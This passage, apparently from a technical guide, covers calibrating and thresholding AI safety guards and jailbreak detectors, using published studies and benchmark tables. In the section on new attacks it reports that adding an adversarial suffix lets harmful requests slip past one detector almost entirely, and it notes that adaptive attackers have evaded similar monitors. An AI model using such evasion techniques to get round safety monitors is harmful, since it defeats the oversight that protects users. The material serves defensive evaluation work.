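| Prompts | 21.1% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 25.7% |
| Answers | 21.3% | 19.8% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 50.8% | 49.1% | 43.9% | 54.2% |
| Answers to jailbreak prompts | 20.3% | 18.1% | 24.6% | 17.9% |

None of these is close to a solution. Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts, which lowered the average ECE for five of the six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. The method adjusts a guard's scores so that a blank prompt scores 50%, though there is little reason to treat that as the right score for a harmless prompt. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the method multiplies its odds of harm by about 200 for every prompt. Its ECE fell almost to zero on the two all-harmful sets and rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation set, as one would expect from a guard that now flags nearly everything.

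Batch calibration has a similar weakness. It pulls the scores of a typical batch towards 50%, even if all or almost none of its items are harmful. An operator who rarely sees harmful content would get far too many flags.

The temperature results are weak partly because Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest and used it everywhere. They also fitted temperatures for three versions of Llama Guard on 100 items from the training data of WildGuardMix, one of the test collections. On that collection's prompts, this reduced the first version's ECE from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the XSTest temperature reduced it only to 26.0%. ECE for the other two versions fell from 26.8% to 19.9% and from 20.5% to 16.4%. Fitting on 100 suitable labels thus removed between a fifth and a third of the error. Correcting the rest may also require a shift, but they didn't test affine scaling.

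If a guard is already close to calibrated, adjusting a single temperature can be enough. Na reduced ResponseGuard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5% this way.

Developers can also address calibration during training. Pham and colleagues presented each case in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's log. They penalised the guard when its confidence in one format exceeded the average probability it gave the correct label in the others, with a smaller penalty for too little confidence. Average ECE on the three unfamiliar test sets was 7.9%, compared with 30.0% without the penalty and 18.5% with temperature scaling instead. The comparison with temperature scaling is imperfect because the scaled model must have differed from the unrepaired one in some other way. Its F1 was two points lower on one set, and a temperature can't move a score across 50%.

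Lek and colleagues didn't recalibrate any of the rival guards, so their results don't show how much of LLaDA-Guard's advantage would remain if the rivals' scores were corrected with a two-parameter mapping. This doesn't matter to operators who can't make that correction, but a comparison with recalibrated rivals would be more useful to everyone else.

### What no re-mapping can repair

None of these methods can move a harmful item above a benign one that outranked it. Isotonic regression can seem to do so because pooling can raise AUROC. In the earlier six-item example, AUROC rises from 0.72 to 0.78 because it gives half credit for a tie and none for a wrong order. But pooling adds no information about the items, and an operator can no longer set a threshold between those that are now tied.

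Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so multiplying the log-odds or adding a constant has no effect. Isotonic regression can replace these scores with the observed share of positives at each one, as pooling did for the earlier guard that scored every verdict as certain, which would reduce ECE to zero on the same data. But the guard would still have only two scores, so recalibration would not help a deployer who needs a stricter threshold.

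Some errors occur because a guard's score for an answer depends too much on whether the prompt is harmful. Liu and colleagues had three versions of Llama Guard judge blank answers, which can't be harmful. The average probability of "safe" was about 63% when the prompt was safe, but 16% to 29% when it was unsafe. Lek and colleagues attached the same 250 safe answers to safe prompts and then to unsafe ones. The share that Qwen3Guard flagged rose by 42 percentage points, compared with 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It rose by less than one point for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and answers. Re-mapping scores can't correct these errors, because a harmless answer to a harmful prompt may have the same score as a harmful answer.

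## Moving scores and thresholds to a new deployment

Recalibration makes a guard's scores accurate for the traffic that supplied the labels. When a deployer moves the guard to other traffic, the scores can become wrong again. If only prevalence has changed, the deployer can correct them with arithmetic, without new labels.

### Correcting for a new prevalence

The log-odds that an item is harmful are the sum of its LLR and the log of the prevalence odds. If harmful items still look the way they did in the old traffic, and so do benign ones, every score keeps its LLR. The deployer subtracts the old prevalence term and adds the new one:

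new log-odds = old log-odds + log(π_new / (1 − π_new)) − log(π_old / (1 − π_old))

Suppose a guard calibrated for a balanced test gives a prompt a 90% probability of harm, which is a log-odds of 2.2. The old prevalence term is 0 because the test is balanced. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the new term is −6.9, so the log-odds become −4.7 and the probability falls to about 0.9%. The public chatbot flags prompts at 9.1% or above, so it should let this one through, though it would flag the prompt without the correction.

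*Shift Happens* (2021) gives the same correction for any number of classes. The correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new prevalence to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to one. Flores and colleagues derive the two-class version from the fact that the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on prevalence.

The correction keeps the order of the items, so it matters only when it moves some of them across the threshold. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that the effect may be small when the classes are well separated. In the earlier example, classifier A's scores suit a prevalence of 1%. If the chatbot used them, the correction would lower the top score from 64% to 15% and the middle one from 3% to 0.3%, but the chatbot would still flag only the high group.

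### When a prevalence is unknown

The correction needs both the old and the new prevalence. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) points out that, for a trained classifier, the old prevalence is the share of harmful items in its training data. Developers of guards don't always publish this figure. If 20% of the training items were harmful and the deployer assumes 50%, all the corrected odds of harm are a quarter of what they should be. The guard then makes decisions as if a miss were only a quarter as bad as the deployer believes.

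A deployer can try to estimate the new prevalence from unlabelled traffic. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), two approaches dominate. One uses the guard's known error rates:

prevalence = (share of traffic flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

When harm is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can make this estimate far too high or too low. A guard with 90% recall and 5% false alarms flags 5.085% of traffic at a prevalence of 0.1%, and the formula recovers the 0.1%. But if the false-alarm rate on the new traffic is 6%, the guard flags 6.08%, and the formula, still assuming 5%, gives a prevalence of 1.3%, about 13 times too high.

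The other approach, expectation-maximisation (EM), starts with a guess at the prevalence and corrects every score for it. The average of the corrected scores becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the guess stops changing. EM relies on the scores being accurate probabilities. In a simulation in *Typed Decision Models*, the EM estimate got worse as calibration got worse, especially when the scores were underconfident, though it stayed far closer to the truth than with no correction. EM also leaves a score of exactly zero at zero.

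*Label Shift Estimation* proposes a variant that consistently beat EM on two standard small-image datasets. This is weak evidence that it would do so on traffic in which one prompt in a thousand is harmful. A deployer with such traffic would do better to calculate the decision for several plausible prevalences and see whether it changes.

### What arithmetic can't correct

*Shift Happens* describes two other kinds of change. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input doesn't. A classifier can still perform worse after this shift unless it was already as good as any classifier could be. For example, a guard that too readily flags text with medical vocabulary will raise more false alarms at a hospital than it did in a general chatbot. In concept shift, the correct answers themselves change, as when an operator adopts a new policy.

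*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examines the scores of software that detects cars with a laser scanner, and lists reasons why a threshold can meet a risk limit in one condition but exceed it in another. Three of them apply to guards: a different share of positives, scores that have moved along the scale, and scores that separate the classes less well. Knowing which of these has happened helps in choosing a repair, because a new threshold fully compensates only for scores that have moved.

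| What changes | Effect on the scores | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence only | None within each class | Add a constant to the log-odds |
| Scores move but keep their order | Old thresholds flag the wrong share | New threshold or recalibration, using labels from the new traffic |
| New content or attacks the guard can't recognise | Harmful and benign items overlap more | A better guard or more training |
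| Definition of harm | Some correct labels change | New labels, and a new instruction or more training |

AUROC on the new traffic can reveal the third problem but not the first two, because it measures only separation.

### A 5% threshold on real users' prompts

Developers often choose a threshold using curated prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested how well such thresholds carry over to real users in *Beyond AUROC*. They ran five jailbreak detectors on each of four language models. Four of the detectors read signals inside the protected model, and a simpler one measures how unusual the text is.

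A detector called MTK was set to flag 5% of benign prompts in Dolly, a curated set of instructions. At the same threshold, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign prompts from ToxicChat, depending on the language model. A change in prevalence can't explain this, because the false-alarm rate counts only benign prompts. Chance doesn't explain it either, since setting the threshold on only 200 prompts could plausibly have raised the rate only to about 9%. On WildChat prompts, thresholds set on Dolly flagged more than 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

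Setting the threshold on ToxicChat prompts instead brought MTK's false-alarm rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But average recall over 12 attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. The higher recall had come with a false-alarm rate that the operator hadn't agreed to.

When harm is rare, deployers can easily make this repair by setting the threshold so that the guard flags the intended share of their unlabelled traffic, because nearly all of that traffic is benign. They will find it harder to measure how much harm the guard then misses.

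### New attacks and new formats

MTK misses some attacks almost completely, which the averages don't show. One family, SAA, adds a suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-3, MTK's AUROC for this family was 0.918, yet at the 5% setting it caught only 0.2% of the prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues then built a version with 850 different requests. MTK caught 0.7% of them with the suffix and 96.9% without it, so an attacker could get past the detector by adding the suffix to a request it would otherwise have caught.

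On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. A small error in the threshold can therefore cause the detector to miss most attacks of one type.

MTK compares each prompt with a bank of harmless and malicious examples, so one way to update it for a new attack is to add examples of that attack. On Llama-3, adding SAA examples raised recall on SAA from 0.2% to 100% but lowered average recall on the other 11 families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, recall on SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average recall on the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the old tests after every such update.

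These attacks were all published. Tehabsim and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the detector, but they cite earlier work in which such attackers evaded similar monitors. A threshold's recall on known attacks is therefore an optimistic estimate of its recall against an attacker who can keep trying.

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) try to avoid depending on known attacks by training detectors only on safe examples to flag anything unusual. On Llama-3, one detector caught 45.7% of unsafe items at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 90.5% for a simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples.

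Unusual content is often harmless, though. When Chen and colleagues added two unfamiliar kinds of benign text to the test, this detector's AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across six models. At 0.265, the detector scores a harmful item above a benign one only about a quarter of the time.

They repaired this with labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new benign data. The detector groups similar inputs into clusters, and they fitted a separate scale and shift for each cluster. Unlike ordinary recalibration, this can change how items from different clusters rank against each other. AUROC rose to at least 0.962 on all six models. However, the labelled items came from the same sources as the test items, so the result doesn't show that the repair would work on an attack that appears later.

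The format of the input can also change. A guard trained on single prompts may have to judge a log of an AI agent's actions or apply a policy a user wrote. Pham and colleagues tested UniGuard under this kind of change. On development data, they chose a confidence threshold at which UniGuard would decide at least 80% of cases itself and send the rest for review. They then applied that threshold to three new benchmarks. The shares of items UniGuard handled, given earlier, come from this test.

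| Benchmark | Decided without calibration training | F1 on these | Decided with calibration training | F1 on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent logs) | 34% | 87.5 | 73% | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench (policies) | 42% | 79.9 | 78% | 67.2 |
| DynaBench (policies) | 41% | 85.4 | 76% | 82.3 |

An operator that had hired enough reviewers for 20% of cases would have had to review 22% to 27% with the calibration training and 58% to 66% without it. The model had a higher F1 without the training, but it also decided far fewer cases, and these were probably the easier ones, so the higher F1 doesn't show that it was more accurate. A fairer comparison would have adjusted both versions to decide the same share of cases.

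A detector that reads a model's internal signals can need a new threshold when the developer updates that model, even if the detector and the traffic stay the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts such a detector as damaged if its false-alarm rate at least doubles, or falls to half or less, after the update. A drop counts as damage because the detector may also be letting more harm through.

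### One guard on three datasets

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tests what happens when an operator takes a model's stated probabilities at face value. System One models answer a yes-or-no question with a score between 0 and 1 instead of writing text. The vendor of Jev, the first such model, says its scores are well-calibrated probabilities. The study covers four commercial models, a small open model called Kev (with and without fine-tuning), and several baselines. Four of its six datasets concern moderation or safety, and the other two concern which documents a search system should keep.

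Messoudi and Mansar ran the smallest Qwen3Guard as one baseline on three of the datasets. WildGuardMix and Aegis contain harmful prompts, and S-Labs contains prompt injections, instructions meant to hijack a model.

| | WildGuardMix | Aegis | S-Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share harmful | 44.4% | 67.0% | 50.0% |
| AUROC | 0.950 | 0.929 | 0.968 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.464 |
| ECE | 8.5% | 27.7% | 47.4% |

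The guard ranks items well on all three, and best on S-Labs. But its Brier score there is 0.464, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% every time. An evaluator who looked only at AUROC, which measures ranking, would wrongly conclude that the guard had transferred well.

Prevalence is not the cause, since correcting for the change in prevalence from WildGuardMix to S-Labs would multiply all the odds by just 1.25. The injections in S-Labs still scored higher than the benign prompts, but about 92% of them scored below the 15% threshold, so the guard let them through along with every benign prompt.

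Part of the problem may be that Messoudi and Mansar used the probability of the verdict "unsafe" as the score and left out "controversial", which lowers the score of borderline items. In the Qwen team's tests, the largest version did much better on Aegis when "controversial" counted as unsafe. The guard's definition of harm is probably also a poor match for S-Labs, because a prompt injection needn't ask for anything harmful.

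### The harmful share of what gets through

Messoudi and Mansar measure risk as the false omission rate, which is the share of harmful items among those the system lets through:

risk = harmful items let through / all items let through

This is easy to explain to a manager, but it depends heavily on prevalence. A guard with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has a risk of 9.5% on a balanced test and 0.1% at a prevalence of 1%. At that prevalence, an operator could switch the guard off and have a risk of only 1%, which meets every budget in the study. Those budgets range from 5% to 50% and suit datasets in which about half the items are harmful. An operator with little harmful traffic needs a much smaller budget.

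If the scores are calibrated, setting the threshold equal to the risk budget keeps the risk within it, because every item let through has a score below the threshold. The average risk is usually well below the budget. Jev was fairly well calibrated on WildGuardMix, with an ECE of 3.4%. With the threshold set to a budget of 15%, its risk was 3.3%, and it let through 68.7% of benign prompts. A looser threshold let through 96.8% of benign prompts and kept the risk within the same budget, at 12.8%.

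Whether that is an improvement depends on costs. The looser threshold lets through some prompts that are each much more than 15% likely to be harmful, and the safer prompts bring down the average. An operator whose cost ratio is 5.7 should flag every prompt that is at least 15% likely to be harmful, however low the average risk is. Operators who know their costs should calculate the threshold from those costs, while a risk budget suits operators who have promised to limit the average risk.

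### Three ways to meet a budget

Messoudi and Mansar compared three ways of choosing a threshold. The first sets the threshold equal to the risk budget and relies on the stated probabilities being accurate. The second uses labelled data to choose the threshold with the fewest false alarms among those whose measured risk is within the budget. The third requires statistical evidence that the true risk is within the budget. They tried each method at six budgets on 47 pairs of model and dataset, giving 282 settings.

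The table shows how often the risk on separate test data exceeded the budget. The totals vary because some methods found no threshold in some settings, or found one that let nothing through.

| Budget | Stated probabilities | Tuned on data | Certified | No certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23 of 34 | 19 of 23 | 0 of 10 | 37 of 47 |
| 15% | 23 of 41 | 20 of 32 | 1 of 24 | 23 of 47 |
| 50% | 4 of 47 | 12 of 46 | 3 of 36 | 11 of 47 |
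| All six budgets | 105 of 250 (42.0%) | 108 of 209 (51.7%) | 12 of 153 (7.8%) | 129 of 282 (45.7%) |

Tuning on data exceeded the budget more often than trusting the stated probabilities, but by much less. The average excess, counting settings within the budget as zero, was 1.2 percentage points for tuning and 7.1 for stated probabilities. The largest excesses were 8.6 and 73.3 points, respectively.

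Tuned thresholds exceed the budget about half the time because tuning picks a threshold whose measured risk is just below the budget, and on new data the risk is about as likely to be slightly higher as slightly lower. An operator who can tolerate a small overrun might reasonably accept this, but a promise to stay within the budget requires a margin.

Certification provides the margin, but in nearly half the settings it found no threshold, so the system must flag everything and is useless. For Qwen3Guard at a 15% budget, certification found a threshold on all three datasets. On S-Labs, the certified threshold let through 93.1% of benign prompts at a risk of 13.5%, so correcting the threshold with labelled data made the guard's good ranking usable. On Aegis, the guard let through only 60.7% of benign prompts at a risk of 11.5%, and at a 5% budget certification found no threshold.

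Fine-tuning helped more than any choice of threshold. At a 15% budget, the open model Kev got a certificate on one of the six datasets before fine-tuning and on all six after 37 minutes of training on about 10,000 examples. But the examples came mostly from the same datasets as the tests, so an operator would need training data that resembles its own traffic.

### Certifying a threshold step by step

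The certification method comes from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). Messoudi and Mansar apply it as follows, with a budget α and a permitted chance δ of certifying a threshold that is too risky:

1. List candidate thresholds from the strictest to the loosest, without looking at the labelled data that will test them.
2. For the first threshold, count the labelled items it lets through, N, and the harmful ones among them, K.
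3. Calculate the probability of seeing K or fewer harmful items among N if the true risk were exactly α. This is the p-value, and it comes from the binomial distribution:

   p-value = Σ (N choose k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k), summed over k from 0 to K

4. If the p-value is at most δ, certify the threshold and test the next one. Otherwise stop.
5. Use the loosest certified threshold. If there is none, flag everything.

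Suppose the budget is 5% and δ is 10%, so that the operator wants 90% confidence.

| Threshold | Let through | Harmful among them | Measured risk | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0.046 | Certified |
| Medium | 120 | 2 | 1.7% | 0.058 | Certified |
| Loose | 200 | 8 | 4.0% | 0.33 | Stop |

The operator uses the medium threshold, although tuning on the data alone would favor the loose one. The loose threshold has a measured risk of 4%, but if its true risk were 5%, a measured risk this low would still occur by chance a third of the time.

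Testing many thresholds would normally increase the chance that one that is too risky passes by luck, but stopping at the first failure prevents this. The procedure can certify a threshold that is too risky only if it certifies the earliest such threshold on the list, and the chance of that is at most δ, however many thresholds the list contains.

The method doesn't require calibrated scores or even a good guard. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that this kind of risk control works regardless of the model's quality. If the guard is poor, the method usually produces no certificate.

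It does require the labelled items to be an independent random sample of the traffic the guard will face. Messoudi and Mansar acknowledge that their six English benchmarks don't show what happens when traffic changes or attackers adapt. Their 7.8% is consistent with the 10% limit but doesn't check it precisely, because they measured it on finite test sets, using one random split of each dataset.

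### How many labelled items this takes

A threshold with no harmful items among the N it lets through has a p-value of (1 − α)^N. For this to be at most δ,

N ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With a 5% budget and 90% confidence, the guard must let through at least 45 items, none of them harmful. The minimum rises to 77 if one item is harmful and to 105 if two are. Reaching the minimum doesn't guarantee success. A guard with a true risk of 2% has only a 40% chance of letting through 45 items with no harmful ones.

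The public chatbot has a prevalence of 0.1%, so a useful budget might be 0.01%. The formula then requires far more labelled items, about 23,000, none of them harmful.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labelled items are needed to certify, at 95% confidence, that a system is right at least 90% of the time when it acts. If the system is actually right 95% of the time, an 80% chance of getting the certificate requires 179 labelled items on which it acts. If the operator wants separate certificates for 50 groups, such as categories of harm, each group needs 450. If the system is right only 91% of the time, each group needs 13,407, or more than 670,000 in total. The margin between the system's true performance and the promised minimum affects the number of items needed far more than the number of groups does.

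To measure an error rate, an evaluator can use the rule of 30 from speaker recognition, which is to collect enough data to observe at least 30 errors. The standard error of a count of 30 is about √30, or 18% of the count, so the 90% confidence interval is roughly plus or minus 30%. Brümmer and de Villiers apply the rule separately to false positives and false negatives, in both the data used to set the calibration and the data used to test it.

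| Purpose | Labelled items needed |
|---|---|
| Measure a 5% false-alarm rate | 600 benign |
| Measure a 1% false-alarm rate | 3,000 benign |
| Measure a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 30,000 benign |
| Measure a 10% miss rate | 300 harmful |
| Certify a risk of at most 5% with 90% confidence | 45 let through, none harmful |

Random samples of traffic contain so few harmful items that most deployers will have to measure misses on a test set with extra harmful items and assume that real attacks resemble those items.

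The rule of 30 also assumes that the errors are independent. The original SAA prompts all make the same request and differ mainly in their suffixes. A guard that misses one will probably miss many others, so 30 misses on them provide much less evidence than 30 misses on unrelated requests. For this reason, Tehabsim and colleagues built their version with 850 requests.

### When a certificate expires

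A certificate applies only to the traffic that supplied the labels. Priye and colleagues tested a system that sorts users' requests by purpose and should decline those outside its scope, with a target of 90% correct decisions. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, only 75.3% of decisions made with the old thresholds were correct. Correcting for the new prevalence raised this to 93.5%, but the system then acted on only 45.5% of requests.

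Changes in the correct answers were harder to repair. When they affected 5% of cases, new labels brought the system back to its target, but it acted on only about half as many requests as before. When they affected 10%, it stopped acting on requests altogether.

Operators can watch the scores for signs of change without labelling anything. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that eventually raised an alarm on changed traffic in all 800 tests. In 106 of them, it also raised a false alarm on a matching stream of unchanged traffic, so only 694 counted as correct detections. Its slowest response was to mixed-language text scored by Llama Guard.

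Such a monitor can't detect a new definition of harm, because the prompts and their scores stay the same. Even in the tests by Priye and colleagues, monitoring detected a 2.5% change in the correct answers only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks. An operator that rewrites its policy should therefore collect new labels immediately rather than wait for an alarm.

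## One set of moderators ranked by each metric

Published comparisons of guards usually differ in their test items and prompts as well as their metrics. *Safety-Flag*, a 2026 benchmark by Yibo Hu, avoids most of this problem. Hu gave the same items to 13 models and released their verdicts and scores, so readers can see how much a ranking depends on the metric alone.

### The items and the models

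Hu took 198 to 200 items from each of seven public datasets, about 1,400 in total, and about half of them are harmful. The items are prompts, prompts with answers, statements about social groups, or descriptions of possibly immoral actions. The general-purpose models all received the same instruction, to answer (A) to flag the item or (B) to leave it alone. The score is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B. These models also output a confidence rating from 1 to 10.

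The labels come from the original datasets. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 check 150 of them, and both models mostly agreed with the labels except on Aegis, where they disputed four or five out of 25, judging by the agreement figures. The two models agreed with each other on 24 of those 25, so some of the moderators' apparent errors on Aegis probably come from wrong labels.

Six of the models are general-purpose, with 7 to 32 billion parameters and technical reports from 2023 to early 2025. Four are guard models of about the same age, and three are reference models, including the newer GPT-5.4-mini. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to the best moderators available now, but the models' age doesn't affect a comparison of metrics. Hu left Qwen2.5-32B out of the official ranking because it ran only once and at different numerical precisions on different datasets. It is still worth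 including because it was the most accurate of the six general-purpose models.

### Five metrics, five orders

The table gives each model's result, with its rank in brackets.

| Model | Accuracy | False alarms | Misses | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% (1) | 18.6% (3) | 8.7% (3) | 12.6% (1) | 1.53 (5) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% (2) | 27.2% (4) | 7.5% (1) | 16.8% (3) | 1.51 (4) |
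| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% (3) | 15.1% (2) | 26.1% (5) | 19.5% (4) | 2.44 (6) |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% (4) | 40.3% (5) | 10.2% (4) | 19.7% (5) | 1.26 (2) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% (5) | 9.8% (1) | 54.1% (6) | 12.7% (2) | 0.73 (1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% (6) | 84.8% (6) | 7.7% (2) | 36.8% (6) | 1.42 (3) |

Llama-3.1-8B has the second-lowest miss rate and the lowest accuracy because it flags 89% of all items. OLMo-2-7B has the fewest false alarms and the most misses because it flags only 28%. With about 700 harmful items, a miss rate near 8% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the order of the three models with the lowest miss rates could be due to chance.

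The two error rates also depend on the wording of the question. When Hu swapped the letters, so that B meant "flag", Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%, while its miss rate rose only from 0% to 3%. On the dataset of immoral actions, the swap raised OLMo's false-alarm rate from 3% to 73% and lowered its miss rate from 80% to 2%. Hu concludes that the choice of model sets the balance between the two errors, but a new threshold would also change this balance. A ranking by false alarms or misses at the default threshold partly measures how a model reacts to the letters A and B.

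Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo have almost the same ECE, although Qwen makes fewer than half as many errors. Qwen's average confidence is about 99% and its accuracy is 86%. OLMo's figures are about 80% and 68%. ECE measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, which is nearly the same for both models.

Hu also splits ECE by class, and reads Llama's 3% on harmful items as good calibration and its 73% on benign items as poor calibration. But even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show such a difference. Suppose it gives 100 items a score of 70%, and 70 of them are harmful. It flags all 100, so it is right about every harmful item and wrong about every benign one. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 30 points for the harmful items and 70 for the benign ones. The split describes which errors a model makes, so it adds little to the false-alarm and miss rates.

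The log loss ranking is the most surprising, with OLMo first and Qwen2.5-32B fifth. Qwen is wrong on 13.6% of items, and these errors account for almost all of its log loss, averaging about 11 each. A wrong verdict adds that much loss only if the model's confidence in it is more than 99.99%. OLMo makes more than twice as many errors, but their average loss is at most 2.3, which corresponds to a confidence of 90%.

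OLMo's milder errors don't make it more useful to a team of reviewers. If the team reviews the half of the items on which each model is least confident, Qwen2.5-32B's error rate falls from 13.6% on all items to 4.4% on the remaining half. OLMo's falls only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because many of its errors are among its more confident verdicts.

### What the verdicts would cost

To compare the models for a particular deployment, an evaluator can combine the two error rates with prevalence π and cost ratio R:

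expected cost per item = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × R × miss rate

The costs below are calculated from the published rates at the threshold Hu tested. They assume that prevalence is 5% and that the rates would be the same in deployment.

| Policy | Equal costs | Cost ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.18 | 0.22 |
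| Gemma-2-9B | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Flag everything | 0.95 | 0.95 |

When misses and false alarms count equally, OLMo has the lowest weighted error of the six models, but flagging nothing would produce less than half as much. When a miss counts as much as 10 false alarms, Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest weighted error and OLMo drops to fourth.

A model's verdicts are cheaper than flagging nothing only if

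recall / false-alarm rate > (1 − π) / (π × R)

At a prevalence of 5% and equal costs, the right-hand side is 19. The left-hand side is 4.9 for Qwen2.5-32B and 4.7 for OLMo. The highest value among the models is 13.6, for Llama Guard 3, so all 13 would do worse than flagging nothing. With a cost ratio of 10, the requirement falls to 1.9, and every model except Llama-3.1-8B meets it.

Hu's chart uses the same cost formula to show which of the six models has the lowest cost at each of 15 combinations of prevalence and cost ratio. Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest cost in nine, OLMo in five and Gemma in one. The chart leaves out the two fixed policies, flagging nothing and flagging everything. One of these would have a lower cost than the best model in all six combinations where that model is OLMo or Gemma. Hu's advice to prefer OLMo when harm is rare is therefore wrong for these verdicts. OLMo is not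 the best choice at any θ, because flagging nothing has a lower cost when θ is below about −1.5 and Qwen2.5-32B has a lower cost when θ is above about −1.6.

For the three deployments used earlier, the normalised costs of the same verdicts are:

| Deployment | Qwen2.5-32B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | 19 | 10 |
| Children's service | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Queue for human review | 1.1 | 5.8 |

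Only the children's service would benefit from either model at the tested threshold. The chatbot and the review queue need other thresholds, and the released scores are the only way to find out how well the models would work at those.

Dedicated guards make fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models on average. Hu tested the guards on six of the datasets, where their false-alarm rates range from 3.8% to 18.7%, compared with an average of 32.9% for the general-purpose models. Without Llama-3.1-8B, that average would be about 23%. The guards' miss rates also vary widely. WildGuard misses 10.9% of harmful items, while ShieldGemma misses 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

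Newer guards can also do worse than flagging nothing when harm is rare. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three guards on 13 datasets. Qwen3Guard had a false-alarm rate of 7% and a miss rate of 46%, and gpt-oss-safeguard had rates of 6% and 49%. If 5% of items were harmful and both kinds of error had equal costs, the expected cost per item would be about 0.09 for Qwen3Guard and 0.08 for gpt-oss-safeguard, compared with 0.05 for flagging nothing. But many of the test items are prompt injections, so the guards might do better on ordinary harmful requests.

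### From log loss to Cllr

Half the items are harmful, so the log-odds of a score equal its LLR, and log loss weights both classes equally. Cllr is therefore log loss divided by ln 2, and a model that ignores its input gets a Cllr of 1.

This conversion is right only if Hu used natural logarithms, which the paper doesn't specify. A rough check against OLMo's log loss of 0.73 suggests natural logarithms, because a model that is wrong 32% of the time and always 80% confident would have a log loss of about 0.67 with natural logarithms and 0.97 with base 2. If Hu had used base 2, log loss would already equal Cllr, and every model except OLMo would still score above 1.

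The last column of the next table shows what each model could achieve using only its verdicts, without its scores. All flagged items get the same LLR and all unflagged items get another, both calculated from the model's two error rates. For Qwen2.5-32B, these LLRs are 1.6 and −2.2.

| Model | Accuracy | Cllr of the scores | Cllr of re-mapped verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 2.21 | 0.57 |
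| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 2.17 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 3.52 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 1.82 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 1.05 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 2.05 | 0.99 |

Taken at face value, all six models' scores are worse than no information. But all six models' verdicts contain some information, and Qwen2.5-32B's contain the most. If a model flags exactly the items that score above 50%, its minimum Cllr can't be higher than the figure in the last column, because this re-mapping keeps the order of the scores. The minimum could be lower if the scores contain useful information that the verdicts leave out.

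Hu recalibrated the scores with a single temperature for each model, fitted on half the items and tested on the other half. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, from 12.5% to 3.8% for Qwen2.5-32B. Llama's ECE was still 11.8%, probably because its scores are too high throughout and a temperature can't shift them all down. Both halves came from the same datasets, so a deployer who fits a temperature on other traffic should expect a smaller improvement, as earlier results from Liu and colleagues suggest.

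Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error without changing any verdicts or the accuracy, because every score stayed on the same side of 50%. It does change decisions at other thresholds. The public chatbot's threshold for flagging an item is an LLR of 4.6, which is a score of 99% on a balanced test. Temperature scaling lowers a 99% score from Qwen2.5-32B to 69%, so the chatbot would no longer flag that item.

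For a deployer who can recalibrate, accuracy happens to rank these six models sensibly, in the same order as the re-mapped verdicts. But it doesn't show that the original scores are unsafe to use at other thresholds. Cllr does show this, but it ranks OLMo first, although OLMo's verdicts contain less information than those of any model except Llama. An evaluator who published only one of these metrics would mislead some deployers about which model to choose or how to use it.

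### A template for publishing results

An evaluator can serve both kinds of deployer by publishing the five items in the table. The last column fills them in for Qwen2.5-32B as far as possible from published results.

| Part | What to publish | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
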